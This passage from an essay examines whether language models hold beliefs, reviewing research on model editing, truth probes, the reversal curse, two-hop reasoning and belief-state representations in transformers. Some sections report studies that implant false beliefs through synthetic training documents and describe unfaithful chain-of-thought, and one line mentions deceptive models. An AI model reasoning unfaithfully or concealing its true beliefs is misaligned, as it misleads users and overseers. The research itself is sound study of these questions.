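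They took these results as evidence that the middle layers store the facts. But a successful edit in one place doesn't show that the fact is stored there. Closing a valve anywhere along a pipe stops the water to a tap, but the water need not be stored at the valve. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) mainly found that the location of a fact according to causal tracing does not predict where best to edit it. It also points out that successful edits alone don't show that editing works better where tracing gives a stronger result, that it has to take place there, or that no other place would be better.

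For Ramsey and colleagues' argument, the fact that editing works matters more than where the edits are made. If researchers can change one answer and leave neighbouring ones alone, the information is separable in at least one sense, wherever it is stored. It is less clear that they are changing a belief. Chalmers notes that after an edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, "Rome has a tower called" still doesn't lead the model to "the Eiffel Tower". Edits also affect "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. An edit that reaches only some wordings seems to change an association between words. How far edits spread to the consequences of a fact is a further question. The experiments used models far smaller than current ones, so they show what is possible in a language model but not how today's systems store facts.

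### More features than neurons

Ramsey and colleagues looked for meaning in single units or small groups of them. A network can also represent something by a direction, meaning a fixed proportion between the activations of many units. Several directions can share the same units.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features of a text: whether it mentions a door, a key or an alarm. Let the features have equally spaced directions, with (1, 0) for the door, (−0.5, 0.87) for the key and (−0.5, −0.87) for the alarm. If a text has several features, the network adds their directions. To read a feature off the activations, we multiply each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and add the results. A positive score means the feature is present.

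| The text mentions | Activations | Door score | Key score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Key | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Door and key | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Door, key and alarm | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are right when one or two features are present, although neither neuron stands for any single feature. When all three are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. Sharing neurons therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

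In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network trained to find them. It learns to reproduce the model's activations through a middle layer in which nearly all units are zero. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading model. They recoded one layer's activations, probably somewhat over 10,000 numbers per token, using 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, though other bridges could also activate it. When the researchers amplified this unit, Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively.

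Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a network might store individual beliefs in a hidden code. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody looking at the memory could point to the sentence. A user can still delete that sentence without affecting the others. They conceded that finding such a code in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but thought that critics had to show that one was likely. Features like the one for the bridge make such a code more likely in language models.

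But most of these features correspond to concepts, and a concept of the bridge is not a belief about it. Chalmers thinks a model can't have a separate unit for every proposition, so it must somehow combine concepts into propositions. He cites 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." If this works more widely, it would show that activations contain separable propositions, as Egan's reply requires, but not that the weights store them separately.

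### Probes for truth

A model can represent that Greg lives in Italy without taking it to be true, for example in a story. Some researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones using only some of the model's activations for each sentence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found probes that did this well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".

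The original statements contained no negations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) reports that when sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" were added, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Guessing would give 50% if half of the sentences were true.

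One possible explanation is that the probes had learned to detect words that are associated with each other, such as "Paris", "capital" and "France". These associations are a good guide to truth in sentences without negation, but inserting "not" can make a true sentence false without changing those words. Adding negations to the training set removes this confusion, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that others are harder to remove. Researchers can only use sentences whose truth is well settled, and nearly all of these are also easy to verify online and accepted by most people in the West. A probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

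In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labelled sentences by looking for something in the activations that, like truth, gives a sentence and its negation opposite values. This method also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it. Many things besides truth are consistent in this way. The sentences true in any possible world are consistent with one another, so consistency alone cannot show which world a model takes to be the actual one.

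### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief. All four come in degrees:

- *Accuracy*: what we read off should mostly be true, for questions on which we would expect the model to be right. True beliefs are then part of the explanation of why the model does so well.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs should be roughly consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they are credences, and rewording should not change them. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
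- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading off beliefs should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model should use the representation, along with other information, to decide what to write.

We can apply these criteria to the mass-mean probe, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced in 2023. To build it, one averages a model's activations for true statements and for false statements, then takes the difference between the two averages as the direction of truth. Marks and Tegmark found such a direction within one class of statements, such as plain statements about cities, so the probe is arguably accurate there.

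It does worse on coherence and uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the direction of truth seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities. To see why this matters, suppose that the average activations are as follows:

| Statements | Average if true | Average if false | Direction of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Negated | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

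A probe that uses the direction for plain statements measures only the first number. That number is 1 for negated statements whether they are true or false, so the probe classes them all as false and is right about half the time, although the activations do distinguish truth from falsity. So when a probe fails on negated sentences, the model may still represent their truth in some other way.

Marks and Tegmark tested for use by giving a model prompts that asked whether a statement was true or false, and shifting the activations along the supposed direction of truth. If the answers get systematically worse, the model was probably using that direction. But answering "true" or "false" is only one of many things a language model does, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that nobody yet has comprehensive tests for use. The test is simple for grammar, because changing a noun from plural to singular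 should make "is" more likely than "are". It is hard to know what to expect for belief, because a deceptive model would need true beliefs as much as an honest one but would write something different.

The mass-mean probe therefore gives at most partial evidence of belief. It is debatable how much its lack of uniformity counts against the model, because uniformity is partly a matter of what is convenient for us. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal, and that better methods could reveal a uniformity we can't see now. Coherence must also be a matter of degree, because requiring full coherence would bring back logical omniscience.

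### Two networks that judge siblings

Probes and edits look for something that a network represents in some cases and not in others. What a network takes for granted in every case is harder to find. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Wittgenstein and ML parameters vs architecture*, compares two networks that judge from photographs of their faces whether two children are siblings. Each photograph is a list of n numbers, v₁ or v₂, and the networks compute

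Network 1: σ(v₁ᵀ A v₂ + b)

Network 2: σ(v₁ᵀ (U + Uᵀ) v₂ + b).

The number b is learned, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as a probability. A is an n-by-n table of learned weights. U has weights only on and above its diagonal. Uᵀ is U flipped across the diagonal, so U + Uᵀ is always symmetric. For 100-by-100-pixel photographs, Network 1 has 100,000,001 learned numbers and Network 2 has 50,005,001.

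Siblinghood is symmetric, so if Jack is Jill's sibling, Jill is Jack's. The post counts a network as believing this if swapping the photographs never changes its answer. Network 1 believes it if it has learned a symmetric table, though in practice the table would be only roughly symmetric. Network 2 believes it even before training, because the symmetry holds for all values of U. The post compares Network 1 to a logical system that stores the symmetry as an axiom, and Network 2 to one that has a special rule for swapping siblings. The same difference between an axiom and a rule arose with Harman's inference from Tuesday to Wednesday.

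In Network 1, the symmetry is a relation between pairs of weights, such as the one in row 3, column 7 and the one in row 7, column 3, so no single weight contains it. It can still be separated from the rest of what the network has learned. Any table A is the sum of a symmetric part S = (A + Aᵀ)/2 and a remainder K = (A − Aᵀ)/2, and the network treats both orders alike for all inputs exactly when K is zero. For example, let n = 2 and let the rows of A be (1, 3) and (1, 2). The rows of S are then (1, 2) and (2, 2), and those of K are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For the photographs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score before adding b is 3 in one order and 1 in the other, while S alone gives their average, 2, in both orders.

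An engineer could therefore remove the belief in symmetry from Network 1 by adding some K, and restore it by removing K, without changing the average score for any pair of photographs. This is close to what happened to Henry's belief about the car keys. K cannot be added to Network 2, so removing the belief would mean building a different network. Neither network fits the example of Clouseau, because the symmetry affects every judgement and so is never idle.

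Defining the belief by behaviour alone is also too broad. If all the weights in U are zero, Network 2 gives every pair of children the same probability, but it still counts by this definition as believing that siblinghood is symmetric. The architecture makes the network's answers symmetric whatever relation it is trained on. If someone trained it to judge whether the first child is taller than the second, it would wrongly give the same answer in both orders.

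The two formal definitions don't separate these networks either. On the derivability account, neither believes that siblinghood is symmetric, because neither stores or derives sentences. On the possible-worlds account, both believe it, but only because siblinghood is symmetric in every possible world. A network that changed its answer whenever someone swapped the photographs would also count as believing it.

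## Whether language models draw the consequences of what they have learned

The derivability account needs a base set and deduction rules, and a language model's weights contain no list of either. A rough substitute for the base set is whatever the model answers correctly when asked directly, plus the sentences in its prompt. The rules could be either a single pass through the network or the reasoning the model can write out before it answers.

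### One pass or many

In one pass, the input goes through each layer once and the network produces the next token. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can carry out in sequence, much as the limit k does for Konolige's robot. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning, adding each token to its input and running again. Later passes can then use the intermediate conclusions it has written down.

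The same weights give very different beliefs depending on whether derivation means a single pass or written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests two models on 25 tasks, with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 25 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On school maths problems, Llama got 9% right when it answered at once and 85% when it first wrote about 180 tokens. Llama therefore believes the answers to most of these problems if derivation means written reasoning, but not if it means a single pass.

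Raising the robot's limit from 1 to 2 only adds a belief, but written reasoning can also make a language model lose correct answers. Both models did worse at recommending films when they reasoned in writing, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that one Qwen model fell from 74.4% to 45.7% on programming problems, although two other models improved. Some losses of this kind come from how answers are scored. In *Omanic* (2026), a test of multi-step questions, written reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on multiple-choice questions but worsened them on open ones, apparently because the scoring program couldn't find the answer in so much prose.

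It is also unclear whether the text a model writes before answering is a derivation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a model that stated a true premise about a question on sport and answered correctly. When researchers shifted its activations towards "yes" as it wrote, it changed its answer and stated the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The push towards a conclusion seems to have produced the premise, which is the reverse of a derivation. Writing first can still help a model answer correctly. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of logic problems rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it could do so.

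### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested one of the simplest inferences. They invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, wrote 30 paraphrases of each, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the paraphrases. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others.

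| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When a question reversed the order, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The training text also stated other facts in both orders, so the model could have learned that such sentences are reversible, but this didn't help.

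Reversal is valid here because each description fits only one person. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that inferring "B is A" from "A is B" is often wrong. For instance, every dog is a mammal, but not every mammal is a dog.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4, then a leading model, about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training text, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal personal information.

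The effect persists in newer models of modest size. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found accuracy near 0% on reversed questions when they gave Gemma 3 4B ordinary next-token training. They also tried training in which a copy of each sentence with some words hidden comes before the full sentence, so that the model has to fill in earlier words from later ones. This raised accuracy on the fictitious celebrities to 45.0%, but accuracy fell back to zero when they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

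This failure could reflect a missing belief, a missing rule, or a stored string that never amounted to a proposition. The model can answer in the order it learned, so something is stored. It also has some form of the rule, because GPT-4 easily reverses such a sentence when it is in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise traces the failure to word order in training rather than to trouble with inverse relations.

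Coda-Forno and colleagues found some support for the remaining explanation, that models store facts as strings, even in models that had learned to reverse them. The activations for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. In the repaired Gemma model, a simple classifier given the difference between two facts' activations could not tell whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. The model seems to have stored each order separately, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

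The possible-worlds account cannot describe a model that has learned "A is B" but not "B is A", because the two are true in the same worlds. The derivability account describes it easily, as a model that has stored one sentence and has no rule for reversing it. But then we need an explanation of why the same model can reverse sentences in its prompt.

### Two facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether language models can answer questions that require combining two facts. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on each fact separately. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models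 could learn how to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

The models answered questions about each single fact correctly, and they usually answered the combined questions correctly if they could write "Hay" first. Without writing it, they did no better than chance. They had therefore stored both facts in a form that written reasoning could use. This is evidence against the view that they lacked the beliefs, and also against the view that they had stored only strings of words.

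Further experiments with Llama 3 8B showed that the result depends on how the model got its premises:

| Source of the two facts | Combined question, without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Separate new training documents | No better than chance |
| The same new training document | Better than chance |
| The prompt, among unrelated facts | Better than chance |
| First fact from new documents, second from the original training | About 20% correct |

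In the last experiment, the new facts were of the kind "Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala", and the model had already learned who created Scala. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so 20% is well short of what perfect combination would give. But Nadia is fictitious and nobody had written down who created her favourite language, so the model must have combined the facts in a single pass.

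Success with facts from the same document is weaker evidence of inference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur together, the model may learn to go directly from one to the other. Questions about real people raise a similar problem, because the training text may contain the combined answer. The leading models they tested also did worse on such questions when they didn't write out their reasoning, though the gap may shrink as models grow.

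Models can also fail to draw a consequence when the premises are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses prompts of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say who was born in the same year as whom, and the last asks for a birth year that takes two steps to find. Guessing would score 33.3%. The models tested had up to 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens. Only the largest transformers (the usual design for language models) beat guessing. They scored about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added to the prompt. These experimental models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result may not hold for those.

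### Facts that work only as the first step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a network small enough to analyze internally. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". Some of these facts also appeared in two-step training examples, while others appeared only on their own. The network eventually learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if the *second* fact had appeared in two-step examples. The first fact did not need to have appeared in them. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

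Suppose the question is about the birthplace of Russ's spouse. The lower layers identify the spouse as Hay, and the upper layers then have to retrieve Hay's birthplace. But when the network learned Hay's birthplace as a single fact, the lower layers retrieved it and the upper layers only passed it on, so the upper layers never learned to retrieve it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first half of this account by replacing the activations that stood for the intermediate entity with activations for the same entity from a different fact. The network gave the right answer after such a swap more often as training went on, and its accuracy on new two-step questions rose in parallel. The network had come to represent the entity in much the same way wherever the entity appeared, which storing only strings would not require.

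They then built a version that sends its output back through the same layers a second time, and it could use single facts as the second step too. Written reasoning may help for a similar reason, since it returns "Hay" to the network's first layer as an ordinary word.

This is a good reason to say that the network lacks a rule, but it is an odd rule to lack. Modus ponens applies to any premises of the right form, while whether the small network combines two facts depends on the second fact's training history, even when its form is exactly the same.

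Larger models may have a similar restriction. In the experiment about Scala, the new fact was the first step and the long-established fact was the second, the order that works in the small network. But storage in the wrong layers can't be the whole explanation for Llama, because it still could not combine the facts when Balesni and colleagues forced it to learn the first ones in its lower layers and the second ones in higher layers.

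### Whether an edit reaches the facts that depend on it

Chalmers reports that after researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Such examples suggest that an edit can change a belief along with its consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this more widely in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, using a collection of 5,000 edits called RippleEdits. They applied three editing methods to five models and found that the edits often changed the intended fact without changing what follows from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods.

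One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports how a newer method, AlphaEdit, did on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects:

| What should follow from the edit | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling | 100% |
| The edited fact as the first of two steps | The profession of Prince's sibling | 48% |
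| Logical properties of the relation | The new sibling has Prince as a sibling | 21% |
| The edited fact as the second of two steps | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 0% |

The perfect score for other names suggests that the edits affect more than one string. The difference between 48% and 0% is the same asymmetry as in Zhang and colleagues' small network, although the models and the way of adding facts are quite different. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark tests consequences only for edits that pass an initial check, so scores for different methods can be based on different sets of facts and may not be directly comparable.

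A separate program can also supply the rules. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, but the model still names Rose as Alice's mother. The program applies the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, queries the model for Carol's spouse, and makes the answer, Mary, Alice's mother in a second edit. The model's answers are then consistent, but the program, not the model, derived the new mother. Konolige also requires rules to be sound, and this one fails for anyone whose father has remarried.

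Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it is often unclear what should follow from an edit. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it might conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. To get a definite standard, they trained a model on sentences generated from a database and calculated the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with the same data would assign after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

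They also doubt that an edit engages whatever means a model has for revising its beliefs. Changing some weights until one prompt gives a new answer is not much like telling someone a fact. When an edit fails to spread, the reason might be that it never produced a belief, in which case the failure reveals little about the model's rules of inference. Edits can also spread too far. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that they sometimes change unrelated facts with similar activations, which no rule of inference would justify.

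### Beliefs implanted by thousands of documents

A slower way to give a model a false belief is to train it on documents written as if the belief were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from believable news items to the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

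One implanted claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents mostly gave answers consistent with all but the most absurd implanted claims. Prompted models did too, but models edited with AlphaEdit did badly.

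In one test, the researchers told each model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted models gave in, while models trained on documents mostly kept the implanted belief and often argued back. Longer reasoning also made little difference to the trained models. Qwen3 32B kept its implanted claims even when it first wrote up to 1,200 tokens of critical reflection.

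A later experiment, reported in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to combine the two methods by training models on such documents to accept any fact that appears in a marked part of the prompt. These models held the facts more firmly than an ordinary model does, but gave them up more readily under pressure than models that had learned the facts themselves from documents.

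Training a model on documents therefore produces something that behaves much more like a belief than editing the model does. It is less clear whether the model derives the consequences. The documents come from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and likely implications, so a model that gives the right safety rules for hot ovens may have read them. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a claim better than paraphrases did, as one would expect if the documents add many sentences to the base set and the model adds few by inference. Some effects do seem to go beyond the documents. For instance, implanted claims about gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model produces such an estimate by reasoning in writing, so it is little evidence of what the model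 can infer in one pass.

The model was also inconsistent about the gravity claim. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. This resembles Lewis's fragmented beliefs about Princeton. A missing inference rule would not explain it, because the model treated the same sentence as true in one task and false in the other.

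### Telling the three readings apart

Four kinds of test help to decide between a missing belief, a missing rule and a stored string:

- *Ask for each premise alone, in several wordings.* If the model fails, it lacks the belief. If it succeeds in only one wording, it may have stored a string.
- *Put the premises in the prompt.* If the model now draws the conclusion, it has some form of the rule, and the trouble lies in how the rule reaches stored facts.
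- *Let the model write.* If it retrieves both premises and combines them, it has stored them in a usable form and lacks only a way of combining them in one pass.
- *Change the stored fact in one form and check the others.* If an edit to "A is B" also changes the answer about B, the two orders share an entry. If not, the model holds two strings, or at least two separate associations.

Judging by the first three tests together, the two-step failures seem to come from a missing rule. The fourth test would be the natural next one for models that have learned to reverse, because Coda-Forno and colleagues measured how far apart the two orders are but did not test whether changing one affects the other.

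### Can anyone write down the rules?

A pass through a network is computable, as Konolige requires of a rule. It isn't sound, since models draw false conclusions from true premises, but one could drop the soundness condition and allow believers that reason badly.

The deeper difficulty is that Konolige's definition keeps the rules separate from the base set, but in Zhang and colleagues' network, what follows from two facts depends on how the network learned the second. One could adapt his device of numbering sentences by labelling each stored fact with its training history and having the rule check the label, as the robot's rule checks the number of steps. For an eight-layer network with artificial facts, this would give a fairly accurate set of rules.

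Nobody could write the labels for a general language model from present evidence. Llama combined a new fact with an old one about 20% of the time, and no known label identifies those cases. What the model can infer also depends on the wording of the prompt and the amount of unrelated text in it, and further training may change it.

Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine is less demanding, requiring only a procedure that answers "yes" or "no" to every sentence in finite time. A language model provides one if someone fixes the form of the prompt, a maximum length for written reasoning, and a deterministic rule for choosing each token. The model's beliefs are then definite, but they depend on those choices as much as on the weights. They also violate the constraint that telling a machine something it already believes should not change its beliefs. For example, a model that can say Russ married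 Hay may be unable to name his spouse's birthplace until the word "Hay" appears in its input.

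## Whether networks represent a distribution over possible states of the world

To apply the possible-worlds account to a language model, we need the set of possibilities the model leaves open, or the credence it gives to each. This doesn't require the model's rules of inference, which nobody can yet write down. Researchers have found distributions over possibilities in the activations of small networks trained on artificial sequences.

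### What a predictor has to keep track of

Suppose a sensor in the house robot's hall prints "a" or "b" every hour. It prints "a" with probability 0.9 if the owner is at home and 0.2 if the owner is out. Whether the owner is at home or out stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.8. The robot sees only the letters and has to predict the next one. A source like this, which moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, is a hidden Markov model.

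The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each state. When the sensor prints "a", an ideal predictor does the following:

1. It multiplies each probability by the chance of an "a" in that state, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "at home" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "out".
2. It divides by the total, 0.55, so that "at home" has probability 0.82 and "out" has 0.18.
3. It allows for the owner's movements, so that "at home" has probability 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.69 for the next hour.

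The chance that the next letter is "a" is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.68. The pair of probabilities (0.69, 0.31) is the robot's belief state. In general, if η is a row of probabilities for the hidden states and the predictor sees the symbol x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in ηT⁽ˣ⁾. For "a", the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.18) and (0.04, 0.16).

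A simpler summary of the past would lose information. If the robot only counted letters, it would treat "ab" and "ba" alike, but the probability that the owner is at home is 0.33 after "ab" and 0.57 after "ba".

Remembering only the probabilities for the next symbol is not enough either. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. If a predictor starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01", the next digit must be the random one. If it sees "10", the 0 could be either the random digit or the start of a new cycle. After either pair, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that digit is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 following "01" and 1 following "10". A predictor that remembered only the probabilities for the next digit would have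 merged the two cases and could not tell which of these would come.

A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Mathematicians have proved that it can predict perfectly only if the summary contains all the information from the past that bears on the future. The proof does not carry over directly to transformers, which have access to the whole input at every step, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis for transformers. A network could also contain this information without storing it as an easily read list of probabilities.

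### Reading belief states from activations

In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Since they had built the process, they could calculate the correct belief state for every input, meaning the probability of each hidden state. They then looked for weighted sums of the 64 activations after the last layer that would reproduce these probabilities. This is a probe that predicts a distribution instead of "true" or "false".

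Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one of the three states. For Mess3, the correct points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The probe recovered this pattern from the activations, and did almost as well when fitted on only 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. Pairing the activations with the belief states of the wrong inputs made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle, so the method had not simply imposed the pattern on the network.

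With Mess3, the network might have represented only its predictions for the next token, because these differ whenever the belief states do. A second process makes it possible to distinguish belief states from next-token predictions, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). For this process, no single layer contained the belief states, so the probe needed the activations of all the layers together.

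### How attention approximates the update

The exact update handles tokens one after another, but a transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gets around this. Its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions, add a separate correction for each token:

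belief without evidence + the sum, over all tokens seen, of the shift that each token alone would justify.

The corrections shrink with each step into the past by a constant factor, which is 0.6 in the sensor example. If the sensor prints "a" twice, the later "a" adds 0.191 to the probability that the owner is at home and the earlier one adds 0.115, giving 0.5 + 0.191 + 0.115 = 0.806. The exact answer is 0.746. The sum is too high because the first "a" already made the second more likely, so the second should have counted for less.

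In the trained transformer, attention produced a fractal close to the one this formula predicts and visibly different from the correct one. The next part of the layer, which transforms the activations at each position separately, stretched and compressed this fractal into nearly the correct one.

The theory also predicted that a single attention head would be unable to handle some processes. If the owner usually changed places every hour, an "a" from one hour ago would be evidence that the owner is out now, and the corrections would alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head did worse on processes of this kind, and that adding a second head solved the problem.

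This is better evidence than the probes alone that the network performs something like belief updating. It also raises the question of which value counts as the network's credence on the possible-worlds account, because one network can contain both 0.806 and 0.746 for the same proposition at different depths. The better candidate is 0.746, because the output depends on it more directly.

### Many small distributions instead of one large one

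The house robot's table has eight possible worlds. A distribution over them takes seven numbers, since the probabilities sum to one and the eighth follows from the rest. A distribution over the possible answers to thirty yes-or-no questions would take more than a billion numbers. If the answers are independent, one probability for each question is enough.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents several hidden processes with one joint distribution or with a separate distribution for each. They ran five processes side by side and gave each combination of the five outputs its own arbitrary token, 432 in all, so that nothing in a token showed that it had parts. A joint distribution over all the hidden states would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions would together vary in only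 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the parts of the activations for different processes were nearly at right angles.

The network tended to use the smaller format even when it was inaccurate. In another experiment, some tokens were replaced at random, which makes the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The transformers still used about ten dimensions early in training and expanded later only if there was enough noise. When 20% of the tokens were random, the transformers stayed close to the smaller format, although it lost some information.

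The information it loses matters for belief. In the earlier example where the robot was unsure about the door, its credences were 0.6 that the door is locked, 0.7 that the key is in the drawer, and 0 that the door is locked and the key is elsewhere. If the robot stored only the first two numbers and treated them as independent, it would give the last possibility a credence of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. It would then no longer be certain that if the door is locked, the key is in the drawer. A large language model with the same bias could have sensible credences about single facts but lose some of the connections between them. This is only a possibility, because these experiments used small transformers.

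### Changing a belief state

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) combined probes with interventions in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They trained four-layer transformers on eight-token sequences produced by two simple agents, each receiving the other's output as input. The hidden states of this process are the agents' memories. After training, probes recovered the correct belief state about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992.

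They then changed the network's belief about one agent, a method they call belief patching:

1. They took two sequences and calculated the correct beliefs about both agents after each.
2. They changed the activations for the first sequence in the way that corresponds to replacing its belief about one agent with the belief from the second sequence.
3. They compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal predictor that had the same mixture of beliefs.

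To score the result, they used a standard measure D of how far one probability distribution is from another:

gap closed = 1 − D(edited prediction, target) / D(unedited prediction, target).

Patching one agent closed about 98% of the gap. Moving a belief part of the way also moved the predictions part of the way, which suggests that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than just memorizing separate cases.

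The patching matters because the probes would have looked fairly successful even on an untrained network. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the two agents' roles, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 on a network with random weights. Such a network can't predict anything, but its activations still carry information about the tokens it has received, and with short sequences a probe can recover much of the belief state from that information. They also found that probes sometimes pick out directions in the activations that correlate with the belief state but have little effect on the output. To patch successfully, they had to fit a map from belief states to activations instead.

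Patching did not always work. In two loops that included a different kind of agent, it closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, but in the fourth it moved the predictions further from the target than no edit at all (−41%). The researchers cannot yet explain this. They made the edits after the last layer, where only the calculation of the next-token probabilities remains, so the result shows that this calculation depends on the belief state, but not that the network uses one belief state to work out the next.

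### Board games and described scenes

In a game such as Othello, the moves so far determine the position of every piece. The belief state of a predictor that correctly applies the rules therefore gives probability 1 to a single position. Shai and colleagues use this to explain why Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2022, and Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, could find the state of the board in the activations of transformers trained on Othello. The board determines which moves can follow, so representing it helps a network predict moves.

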